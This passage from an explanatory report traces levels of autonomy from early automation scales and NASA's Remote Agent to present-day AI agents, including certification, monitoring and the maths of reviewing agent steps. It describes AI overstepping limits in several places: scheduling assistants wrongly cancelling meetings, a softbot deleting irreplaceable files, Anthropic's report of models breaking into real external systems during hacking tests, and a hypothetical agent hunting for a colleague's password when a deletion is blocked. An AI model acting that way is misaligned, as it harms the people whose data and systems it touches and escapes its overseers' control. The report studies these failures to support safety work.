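More than twenty years later, Shneiderman (2020) argued that designers need not give up human control to gain automation, and proposed rating the two on separate dimensions, with both as high as possible. In another version of the paper, Shneiderman called the ten-level scale "mind-limiting", because it implies that any gain in automation is a loss of control. A digital camera can provide high levels of both. It sets focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer chooses the picture, sees the result and can override the settings. Having both is harder when there is no time to look at the result, or no way to undo it. If the valve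 has to close within a second of a leak, the operator can set the conditions in advance but can't take part in the decision.

### Changing the division during the work

*What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) attributed many failures of automation, including losses of efficiency and safety, to designers who fixed its type and level in advance. Researchers had begun to develop adjustable autonomy as the alternative in the late 1990s, and AAAI held a symposium on it in 1999.

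NASA researchers needed adjustable autonomy for crewed missions to Mars. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (1998), Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues listed several things a crew might adjust: how complex a command the system accepts, how many of its subsystems run by themselves, when it may override manual control, and how long it operates alone. An astronaut repairing a pump could then take control of that pump while the system continued to control the air supply.

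*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) described software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. The assistants learned from their users when to decide and when to ask, but some made mistakes. One generalised too far from its examples and cancelled a meeting with the user's division director. Another wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting when it got no reply before a time limit. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes at a time.

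The researchers concluded that a single choice between asking and acting was too crude. An assistant should plan a sequence of transfers: ask the user, wait a while, perhaps delay the meeting to gain time, then decide by itself. In a simplified version, it should wait another minute only if

p × (U − A) > c

where p is the chance that the user answers in that minute, U is how good the user's decision would be, A is how good the assistant's own would be, and c is the cost of waiting. With invented values of U = 10, A = 6 and p = 0.2, a minute's wait is worth 0.8. Half an hour before the meeting, waiting costs almost nothing, so the assistant waits. As people begin to gather in the room, the cost rises past 0.8, and the assistant should then decide for itself. If the user is on a flight and p is close to zero, it has no reason to wait at all.

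The rule depends on the accuracy of the assistant's estimates. If the assistant overrates its own judgment and estimates A at 9.5, it will calculate that waiting is worth only 0.1 and will rarely give the user a chance to correct it.

Either the person or the computer also has to decide when control passes between them. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* compared computers that suggested a change with computers that ordered one. A suggestion leaves the person in charge but gives them another decision to make, often when they are busiest. An order spares them that effort, but the computer then controls the division of labour as well as its own part of the work.

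### People at another place and time

In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell (2015) objected to the assumption behind many of these scales that progress leads from remote control to machines working alone. He was an engineer and historian at MIT who had worked with undersea robots. In the deep sea, in space and in the air, the most useful machines were usually those that exchanged information with people and worked with more or less independence as the situation required.

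He also argued that an autonomous machine still carries out decisions that people made earlier and elsewhere. At level 10, the undersea vehicle would ignore its operator, but a programmer would have decided months before which pressure reading to treat as a leak. If the vehicle closes the wrong valve, an investigator should therefore question the programmer as well as the operator.

Mindell's point is easy to accept for a machine whose rules people wrote. It needs qualification for a trained model, because there may be no programmer who decided how the model would respond to a particular leak, although people still chose its training, its tools and its job. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports a further complaint that the levels do not specify who is responsible for the outcome.

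### Five roles for the user

Levels of autonomy came back into use with agents built on large language models. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) defined five levels by the role the user plays. They considered how, at each level, the same agent with the same model and tools might handle a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

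| Level | User's role | What happens | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request | Decide every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share a plan; the agent summarises reports while the user analyses data | Take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore further | Pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
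| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a decision on the report's format | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the log or switch the agent off |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the literature, because the user at level 1 does most of the planning. The user can also be another AI agent, such as a chatbot that sends a medical question to a specialised program.

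Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching.

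They propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body would test the agent and, if satisfied, certify the highest level at which it may operate in a given environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent was given a new tool or environment. Certificates could also help developers combine agents by showing each agent's level, since a team of only level 1 agents would do nothing until it received instructions.

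The test that Feng and colleagues propose mixes design choice with capability, which their main claim keeps apart. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches the required score. If it fails, the testers repeat the tasks with more and more human help until it succeeds. An agent could therefore end up at level 4 either because its developer made it wait for approval or because it wasn't good enough to succeed without a hint.

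A certified level would not measure danger either. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money after a single click of approval carries risks close to those of a level 5 agent that needs no approval. They also worry that users will approve requests without reading them, a problem similar to that of Bainbridge's bored operator. Users may not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite a study in which some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how far it would go.

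Other researchers have nevertheless begun to use the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) places every level 5 agent in its highest risk class. It also places an agent in that class if the agent receives the top score on any of twelve risks, one of which is operating without real-time oversight. The autonomy level therefore adds little at the top of the scale, where it would matter most.

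### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses two scales. The researchers work for the oil company ExxonMobil and wanted a procedure that its engineers, lawyers and risk staff could all apply.

| Level | What the agent is capable of | What the company allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognising patterns or simple reasoning | One small task each time a person calls it |
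| 2 | Reasoning that helps people decide | Advice, which people act on themselves |
| 3 | Planning and using tools for a task that people define | Several steps under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit them |
| 4 | Planning open-ended work from a goal | Pursuing a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps |
| 5 | Running and adapting a whole operation | Acting within a policy, without routine supervision |

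Reviewers first assess capability, which sets the highest level they may allow. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if it isn't, try a lower one. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the company should redesign the system.

One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan the whole repair, which is capability level 4, but the company runs it at level 3, where a person approves consequential steps. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data, although staff can check the results and reverse most changes. Another system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of level 3 but only gives advice. Its conclusions are hard to verify against independent data, and a wrongly sized piece of equipment can't be replaced once it is down the well.

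Feng and colleagues describe how a user and an agent interact, and Zheng and colleagues add a reason for choosing one arrangement over another. Their assumption that capability sets an upper limit on autonomy is doubtful, because people can leave a machine unsupervised even if it does few things well. Shoch and Hupp's worm ran all night without supervision, though it had almost no ability to reason. A permitted level of autonomy also needs enforcing, which the company does by limiting repeated steps, checking whose authority the agent is using, and keeping records that nobody can alter.

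How much freedom an agent has also affects whom people blame. In a study by Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, about 160 people judged a fictional case in which an AI system hacked bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the loss.

| Who chose what | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 82 | 62 |
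| The user asked for money, and the AI chose the hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both | 48 | 78 |

The responsibility ratings changed sharply when the AI chose the means, which Castelfranchi calls executive autonomy, but hardly at all when it also chose the goal, which he calls motivational autonomy. These were ordinary people's reactions to short stories, and a court might well decide differently.

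### Autonomy in legal definitions

Some legal texts now mention levels of autonomy without numbering them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and traced most of the definitions in them to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD had drawn heavily on Russell and Norvig's textbook, which is how the agent view of the 1990s reached the law.

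In 2019 the OECD wrote that AI systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act put a similar phrase in the preamble, and the final Act of 2024 includes it in the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). The OECD's 2019 definition also referred to "human-defined objectives", but its revised version and the Act refer to explicit or implicit objectives, which a person need not have defined.

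The Act's preamble describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this excludes only systems that work entirely by manual human control. A program that needs a person to type in its data but then produces a result by itself has enough autonomy, so MYCIN, with its 43 prompts, would meet this part of the definition. Sun and colleagues found the OECD's account similarly loose, since it allows people to serve as a system's sensors or actuators. A program that calculates a credit score for a bank clerk to act on still counts as an AI system, though one with little autonomy.

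This breadth makes sense in a law that has to cover advice as well as action, but it means the word "autonomy" excludes very little.

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon much more narrowly. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, applies the term to a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if it steers itself towards them.

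On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the boundary lies between levels 5 and 6. A gun that waits for approval of each target is semi-autonomous, while one that fires unless somebody objects is autonomous, even if an officer is watching throughout. A drone that flies itself across a country but attacks only what its operator has selected is not an autonomous weapon, because the definition concerns only one function. Unlike the phrase in the AI Act, the definition specifies exactly which human action an engineer should look for.

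### How long an agent can work, and how long people let it

Roboticists have long measured autonomy by time. The human-robot interaction guide describes "neglect tolerance", the time for which a person can leave a robot alone. If a robot can work for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can in principle look after ten such robots:

number of robots = 1 + (time alone ÷ time for attention)

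But a count of interruptions leaves out how much each instruction contains. In the University of Queensland guide's example, a pilot who tells an aircraft to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane has delegated more than one who has to give it coordinates, heights and speeds, even if both instruct it equally often.

The best-known measure for today's AI agents is the time horizon of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in 50% of attempts. In November, METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reach up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and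 now doubles about every 3.6 months.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task is

1 ÷ (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 27 hours and an assumed k of 1, the model would complete half of the 27-hour tasks, 80% of those that take a person just under seven hours, and 90% of those that take three. A company that can't tolerate a failure rate of 50% should therefore not read the horizon as the length of job it can safely hand over.

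METR's time horizon measures what a model can do, not how much independence it is given. METR lets the model work on a test task alone, but an employer can require the same model to ask before changing any file. The 27 hours are the time a human would need for the work, and the model may take far less.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examines how much autonomy people allow Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic measured how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026.

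The increase was fairly smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model, as it should have if capability alone determined how long people let the agent run. Anthropic suggested that users were also gaining trust, giving the agent more ambitious tasks and working with a better product. It concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Comparing these run times directly with METR's hours would exaggerate the difference, because an agent can do several hours of human work in 45 minutes.

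People supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every action in advance to watching for trouble, which is closer to level 6 or 7 of the undersea scale than to level 5. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so much of the human involvement depended on the agent recognising when it needed help.

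## The first safety work on autonomous systems, 1991 to 2000

An operator who approves every action can stop a bad one before it takes effect. Machines that act without approval need some other safeguard, and in the 1990s a few researchers tried to provide one.

Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, used a failure outside AI as a warning. In 1991, when New York's electricity supply could not meet demand, the telephone company AT&T tried to help by using its own generators. According to Gordon, this caused a local overload that cut off AT&T's power, and the failure spread through the national telephone network to air traffic control. People had decided to use the generators, but Gordon, who worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, expected software agents to control some such networks in future.

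Other researchers started from fiction. In a 1942 story, Isaac Asimov imagined laws built into every robot, the first of which forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) discussed what the laws implied for information technology. In 1994, two computer scientists at the University of Washington tried to state the first law in a form a program could check.

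### A request carried out too literally

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) discussed software robots, or "softbots", which have no body and act by issuing commands to a real computer, for instance to search old mail or to compress or delete a file. In their main example, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape. In another example, a construction robot fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

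Both machines achieved the goal their operators had set, but the means they chose caused harm. Executive autonomy leaves that choice to the machine. A human assistant would have known that the user wanted to keep the documents.

Weld and Etzioni kept Asimov's rule that the first law takes priority over obeying orders, but they needed a definition of harm that a planner could test quickly. An agent could use a utility function, which ranks states of the world from worse to better, but it might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. Proving in a general logic that each action was harmless would also take too long. A designer could instead engineer a reactive agent, one that doesn't plan, to avoid causing harm, but would have to repeat the work for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

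### "Dont-disturb" and "restore"

Weld and Etzioni's solution was to add two kinds of constraint to a classical planner. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false. To protect files that have no tape copy, a user could write, in plain notation:

dont-disturb (f is on tape OR f exists as a file)

Here f stands for any file. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every file and after every step of the plan,

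condition true at the start → condition still true

The agent must therefore avoid new damage but needn't repair old damage. If a constraint protects private files from other readers and one file is already readable, the agent can leave it that way. Constraints defined like this never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. Suppose the action is deleting a document called paper.tex. Once the file is gone, the constraint's condition will hold only if the document is on tape. It isn't, so the deletion is a threat, and the planner has four possible responses.

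| Response | When the planner can use it | In the case of paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Impossible, because the document exists |
| Confront | The effect happens only under some condition, which the planner can prevent | Impossible, because the command always deletes the file |
| Evade | Something else can keep the constraint true | Copy the document to tape first |
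| Refuse | Always | Leave the document alone and look for another way to free space |

If every way of freeing the space would break a constraint, the agent refuses the user's request.

A "restore" constraint is weaker because the agent may violate it while working, but should satisfy it again by the end. For example, a softbot that uncompresses files to search old mail should compress them again afterwards. The planner first finds a safe way to achieve the goal, ignoring restore constraints, and then adds whatever cleanup it can. If the goal requires leaving a file uncompressed, the file stays uncompressed. A dont-disturb constraint therefore outranks the user's goal, which outranks a restore constraint.

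Ignoring tidiness at first saves time, but it can lead the planner to choose a method that leaves a mess that can't be cleaned up, even when a cleaner method was available. Weld and Etzioni had not run into this problem in the cases they tried, because most computer commands, like most actions in a kitchen, are easy to reverse.

### What the constraints left unsolved

The agent protects only what somebody has listed. A softbot could replace the contents of paper.tex with a blank page and free almost as much space as it would by deleting the file. This would not violate the constraint, because a file called paper.tex would still exist. The user would have to add another constraint to protect the contents, and perhaps more after that. Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right definition of harm, and they asked whether such constraints were the right way to represent it.

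An agent can also cause harm by using too much paper or money to reach a goal, even if its user is willing for it to use some. Weld and Etzioni suggested telling the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but this could again require it to compare every plan.

The basic test takes little computation, about ten comparisons for an action with five effects and a constraint with two parts. But nobody could say in general how the constraints would affect the whole search for a plan. Ruling out bad actions leaves fewer plans to consider, which can speed up the search, but the planner may also have to search much further for a safe plan, or may never stop.

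The most serious limitation was that the planner assumed it had complete and correct knowledge of the world at the start, that its actions always had the predicted effects, and that nothing else changed the world while it worked. On a shared computer, a colleague might edit paper.tex after the softbot copied the file to tape but before it deleted the original. The edits would then be lost even though the plan satisfied the constraint.

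Weld and Etzioni also considered the second half of Asimov's law, which covers harm through inaction. Computers already offered a simple form of this protection when they asked users whether they really wanted to delete all their files. But an agent that guarded people against their own mistakes would not know what they were trying to do or when they had finished, and people would probably find it extremely annoying. The agent might also neglect its work to keep looking for dangers it could prevent.

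### A spacecraft that received goals

NASA soon put a planner, the Remote Agent, in charge of a spacecraft, Deep Space 1. On 17 May 1999 the agency's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) announced that this was the first time AI software had taken primary command of a spacecraft. Deep Space 1 was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth, a distance that a radio signal takes more than six minutes to cross.

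Controllers traditionally send a spacecraft a long list of commands with exact times. The Remote Agent worked from goals instead. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, report that the goals for its flight included spending an hour a day on determining the spacecraft's orbit and running the ion engine for no more than 12 hours. It combined three programs, which would handle the first of these goals as follows:

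1. The planner finds in its model of the spacecraft that determining the orbit requires pictures of certain asteroids. It asks the navigation software which ones, schedules the pictures, and adds a turn to point the camera.
2. The executive breaks each task in the plan into commands, sends them one at a time, and checks that the camera stays on while it is in use.
3. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compares the commands with the sensor readings. If the two don't fit, it works out which part may have failed and suggests a repair.
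4. If no repair works, the executive keeps the spacecraft idle in a safe state and requests a new plan.

Nothing was certain to break during the experiment, so the team fed the agent false readings. In one test, the camera's switch seemed to be stuck on. The agent tried several times to turn the camera off, then made a new plan in which it stayed on.

NASA also made sure that either the ground team or the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could disable the Remote Agent completely with a single command. If the agent took too long to deal with a fault, the fault protection would shut the agent down and deal with the fault itself. Bernard and colleagues concluded that, with these safeguards, the agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, computing time or transmission capacity, or by issuing a bad command.

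### Testing what nobody could test completely

The agent might face far too many situations to test them all. Its planner might have to produce a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day experiment. The team identified 25 moments at which the shape of the plan would change, ran 88 tests around them, and found two new bugs. The analysis also showed that the planner would fail to find a plan in time if it started at about 0.5% of the possible moments, or roughly 14 minutes in total. The team prepared a procedure for that case and accepted the risk.

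From January 1999 the team did not correct every bug it found. Each correction changed software that had already passed its tests, and the team had too little time on the realistic test equipment to repeat them. A review board therefore voted on each proposed change and rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. The board often chose to fly the software with a known bug and arrange the experiment so that the bug would not matter.

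Another group at NASA had meanwhile tried a different kind of checking, using a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified model of a system can reach. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the group applied it to part of the executive in 1997. They were looking especially for concurrency errors, which arise when several tasks run at once and take turns in an unlucky order. A test run tries only one order, and the tester usually can't choose which.

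They examined the part that prevented tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needed the camera on would lock that condition, so that no other task could turn the camera off. If the camera went off anyway, a monitoring program had to detect this and interrupt the task. Havelund and colleagues checked whether tasks always released their locks when they finished, and whether the monitor always dealt with a broken condition.

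They found five errors. One could leave a lock in place after its task had ended, three could prevent the correct response to a broken condition, and the fifth made the program do some work twice. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably have missed them. Each run of the checker took at most 20 seconds, but people had spent about 12 working weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model.

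One error was in how the monitor went to sleep. After each round of checks, it checked whether anything had changed in the meantime and, if not, slept until the next change woke it. If a change occurred after this last check but before the monitor slept, the monitor missed the signal, and a task could go on running with its camera off. Havelund and colleagues recommended putting both steps in a "critical section", which prevents the computer from switching to another task between them.

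### The deadlock of May 1999

The experiment began at 11:04 a.m. on a Monday, California time. The first surprise was that the planner took a different route to its first plan than it had on the ground. This alarmed the team until they found a harmless cause, which was that the spacecraft held a different list of asteroids from the test equipment. The agent then took pictures, coped with the camera switch and started the engine.

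By about seven on Tuesday morning, it was clear that the agent had not given the expected order to stop the engine. The executive had stopped making progress, although the rest of the agent and the spacecraft were healthy. The executive could still handle simple commands, so the ground team used them to find out more and then ended the experiment. By then the agent had achieved about 70% of its objectives.

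That afternoon the team found the cause, a missing critical section in another part of the executive. Two tasks were supposed to wake each other by sending signals, and this time they ran in the wrong order.

| Moment | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for a new signal and finds none | Is still working |
| 2 | Has not yet gone to sleep | Sends its signal, then waits for an answer |
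| 3 | Goes to sleep and waits for a signal | Is still waiting for an answer |

Neither task could continue until the other did, which is called deadlock. The error had the same form as the monitor's error from 1997. It had not appeared in thousands of opportunities on the ground, or in more than 300 hours of testing the whole system on one of the test installations.

Havelund and colleagues explain that nobody had checked this code after the earlier discovery because their 1997 work was meant to evaluate model checking, not to approve the Remote Agent for flight, and programmers wrote the faulty part after that work had ended. After the deadlock, they tested whether their methods could have caught the error. One group read the program and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Another group built a model from those lines without being told which ones looked wrong, and by Sunday had found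 the deadlock with a model checker.

The researchers already knew that the failure involved communication between two tasks, and several of them recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise therefore shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspected error, but it is weaker evidence that a model checker would have found the error in the whole executive before anyone knew there was a problem.

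The recovery depended on people. Working overnight, the team took about ten hours to design and test a six-hour experiment that would cover the remaining objectives. The team had also written a fix for the deadlock, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. They judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

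The new experiment ran on Friday. This time a message about the state of the engine never reached the agent, for reasons nobody established, so the agent's information about the engine was no longer correct. The team had known that lost messages could cause this. The error was harmless, and the agent completed its remaining tasks.

JPL's announcement, *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), was accurate despite a deadlock during the experiment, because the objectives were a list of abilities to demonstrate, such as planning on board and recovering from a fault.

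The deadlock was dangerous because the engine was already running and would keep running until something ordered it to stop, which the agent failed to do. A test like Weld and Etzioni's, which checks each action before the agent adds it to the plan, would not have helped, because the plan was sound but the agent had stopped carrying it out.

### Checking an agent again after it has learned

A check made before launch may no longer apply to an agent that has since learned, because learning can change its program. Gordon's paper responded to Weld and Etzioni with such agents in mind. She assumed that people had verified an agent's plan before launch, and asked which later changes to the plan would require another check.

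Gordon represented plans as finite state machines, much like the modules in Brooks's robots. In the main example, one rover collects samples on a distant planet and hands them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander that also transmits data to Earth. One requirement is that the second rover must never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting. Another is that whenever the first rover hands over samples, the lander must eventually receive some.

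Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander removes "transmit" from its plan. It doesn't need to check the plan again, because the old plan already allowed every sequence of actions that the shorter one allows, and the first check showed that all of those sequences met the requirements. But Gordon recognised that a plan that allows no sequence of actions also passes every check, so the agent must separately make sure that its plan can still achieve something useful.

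Other changes are less safe. A rover that can't leave the lander might replace "move on" with "stay here". Staying can't lead it to a forbidden action that was previously out of reach, but it might stay for ever, and then a required response might never come. For a single plan, Gordon proved the following:

| Change to the plan | Is a forbidden action still impossible? | Does a required response still always follow? |
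|---|---|---|
| Remove an action, or allow a step in fewer circumstances | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Stay in the present state instead of moving on | Guaranteed | Needs checking |
| Allow a new action, or open a new route between states | Needs checking | Needs checking |

An agent therefore needs a new check to acquire new abilities safely, but not to become more restricted. This is awkward because people mostly want agents to learn so that they can do more.

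Gordon next looked for faster ways to make the remaining checks. In the larger experiments, three agents had 45 states each, giving 91,125 possible combinations. After a change that allowed a new action, a full check of a required response took 48 minutes on average. A test of only the altered step took about six millionths of a second, making it roughly half a billion times faster.

The quick test never passed a change that broke the requirement, but half of its results on these plans were false alarms. Gordon thought this was worthwhile, since an agent could try many other changes in less time than one full check would take. Another method raised no false alarms in the experiments but still took about 40 minutes. The quick test also worked only if all the agents shared one plan. If each agent adapted its own plan, somebody had to combine the plans again, and a fourth agent with 45 states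 would raise the number of combinations to about 4.1 million. With separate plans, only the changes in the first row of the table remained safe without a check.

Forbidden actions were much easier to recheck than required responses. After the same kind of change, even a full check for a forbidden action took only a fifth of a second. Failures like the one on Deep Space 1, where the command to stop the engine never came, involve required responses and are therefore harder to recheck.

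### Keeping the guard outside

Engineers responsible for dangerous machinery were more cautious. In the autumn of 2000, members of a mailing list on safety-critical systems discussed whether anyone could vouch for a program that kept changing itself. Harper reported their advice in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*. Anyone facing the problem at the time should redesign the system without AI, surround the AI with conventional safety devices if the customer refused, and withdraw from the project if that was impossible.

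Harper, a doctoral student working on behaviour-based systems, also explained why mathematical proof would not be enough. Formal methods can show that a program matches its specification, but they can't show that the specified behaviour is safe in the world. The same limit applies to Weld and Etzioni's softbot, which could blank the document even if someone had proved that it never breaks the tape constraint.

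The alternative was to monitor the agent while it ran. Hexmoor and DeSiano (1999), in *Autonomy control software*, describe a Seattle workshop where Chris Landauer and Kirstie Bellman proposed this for agents too complex to guarantee in advance. A supervising program would stop or alter an agent's behaviour whenever it went outside acceptable limits. At the same workshop, Paolo Petta and colleagues warned that an agent's built-in model of the world could become badly wrong over a long run, which would undermine any proof based on that model.

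However, a supervisor needs to know what to look for. On Deep Space 1, the fault protection did not intervene in the deadlock, because the spacecraft was healthy. People noticed the deadlock because they were expecting a command that never came. As part of their preparation, they had forecast the agent's actions so that the right specialists would be on duty for each one.

### What the methods needed to know

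Weld and Etzioni recognised that an agent could do harm by achieving exactly the goal it was given, and Gordon saw that learning could undo a guarantee. The Remote Agent team learned that passing thousands of tests is weak evidence that a program has no errors that depend on timing. But the formal methods in all three projects required someone to write down how the agent or its world worked. Weld and Etzioni's planner needed a correct list of the effects of every action, the 1997 check needed a simplified copy of the program, and Gordon's method needed a plan with a limited number of states.

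Many agents had no such description even then. Most of Brooks's robots could not have used the dont-disturb test, though Maes's network perhaps could have, since each of its modules listed the facts its action would make true or false. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues make a similar point in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* about later systems that learn successful actions without a model of the world. Such a system may play a video game extremely well but can't anticipate that a move will lead to a situation its designers consider dangerous. A large language model can often predict what a command will do, but nobody has a complete list of its possible plans to give to a model checker. The simplest protection on Deep Space 1, a command that disables the agent, does carry over to such agents because it needs no model of how the agent decides. It only requires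 that the agent can't block the command and that somebody knows when to send it.

The dates only loosely fit the estimated five-year delay between AI research and safety research. Weld and Etzioni's paper appeared nine years after the date Maes gives for the start of the new wave of agents, but only a year after Etzioni and two colleagues reported on building softbots. There was hardly any delay with the Remote Agent, whose development began in 1995 and whose first formal check came two years later, while programmers were still writing the code. NASA risked losing a spacecraft, whereas most builders of laboratory robots and softbots could start again after a failure. The wider field took up the subject more slowly. Weld and Etzioni had called their paper "a call to arms", and a 2009 volume on safety and security in multi-agent systems reprinted it.

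## Safety when present-day AI agents act without human intervention

NASA could disable the Remote Agent with a single command, but somebody first had to notice a problem. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems without anyone noticing at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases, all in tests of hacking ability that one outside partner had built. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. One case happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only after finding a batch of overlooked records in August.

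### How an agent's mistake becomes harm

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to remove duplicate customers from its database overnight. The agent deletes the records itself, whereas if the company had asked a model only for advice, an employee would read the list of supposed duplicates before deleting any. If the agent wrongly concludes that two people called J. Smith are the same person, one of them loses an account. On a list, the same mistake would have taken the employee a minute to correct. The damage also depends on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. With a good backup, the company can restore the account in the morning.

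The agent will also meet situations that its developers didn't test. They may have tried it on a hundred sample databases, none of which contained a father and son with the same name and address. In Anthropic's four cases, the untested situation was a real network that the instructions described as simulated, so actions that would have been harmless in a simulation became intrusions.

A trained model can also do things that nobody specified. If the database blocks a deletion, the agent might report the problem or search for a colleague's password. Weld and Etzioni's softbot could avoid only the harms on its list, and the company's list might well omit password searches.

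The longer the task, the more likely all these weaknesses are to cause harm. If an agent wrongly decides at step 40 that a table is obsolete, hundreds of later steps may depend on that mistake. Using many agents adds further risk because copies of one model have the same weights, so they are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. If they can communicate, one agent's bad idea can also spread to the rest.

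### A 0.1% chance, a thousand times

Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and the steps are independent, meaning that a harmful step makes the next one neither more nor less likely to be harmful. The chance that all of 1,000 steps are harmless is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one harmful step is therefore

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. For 100 steps it would be less than 10%.

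A reviewer who checks every step before it takes effect can reduce this risk. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful steps, the chance that any given step causes harm falls from 0.1% to 0.01%.

| Harmful steps the reviewer catches | Chance that at least one gets through in 1,000 steps | In 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 39% | 99% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.5% |

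Making the task ten times longer cancels the benefit of a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful steps. If the reviewer also objects to 1% of the harmless steps, there will be about ten false alarms for every harmful step. After enough false alarms, the reviewer may start approving steps without reading them.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because an agent's steps come from one model following one plan. Suppose instead that 99 runs out of 100 contain no harmful steps, while in the remaining run the agent adopts a harmful plan and a tenth of its steps are harmful. On average, 0.1% of steps are still harmful, but the chance that a run contains any harmful steps is 1% instead of 63%, and the bad run contains about 100 of them.

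A reviewer should therefore end the run at the first harmful step they catch, rather than just block that step. If they block 90% of the harmful steps but let the agent continue, about ten still get through in the bad run. If they end the run at the first catch, harm occurs only when they miss the first harmful step, which happens 10% of the time. The risk per run then falls from 1% to 0.1%.

A reviewer's errors may not be independent. Someone who accepts an agent's excuse for one harmful step will probably accept the same excuse for later steps. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful steps across many tasks could therefore catch none in a task where the agent has a convincing excuse.

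### The break-in at Hugging Face

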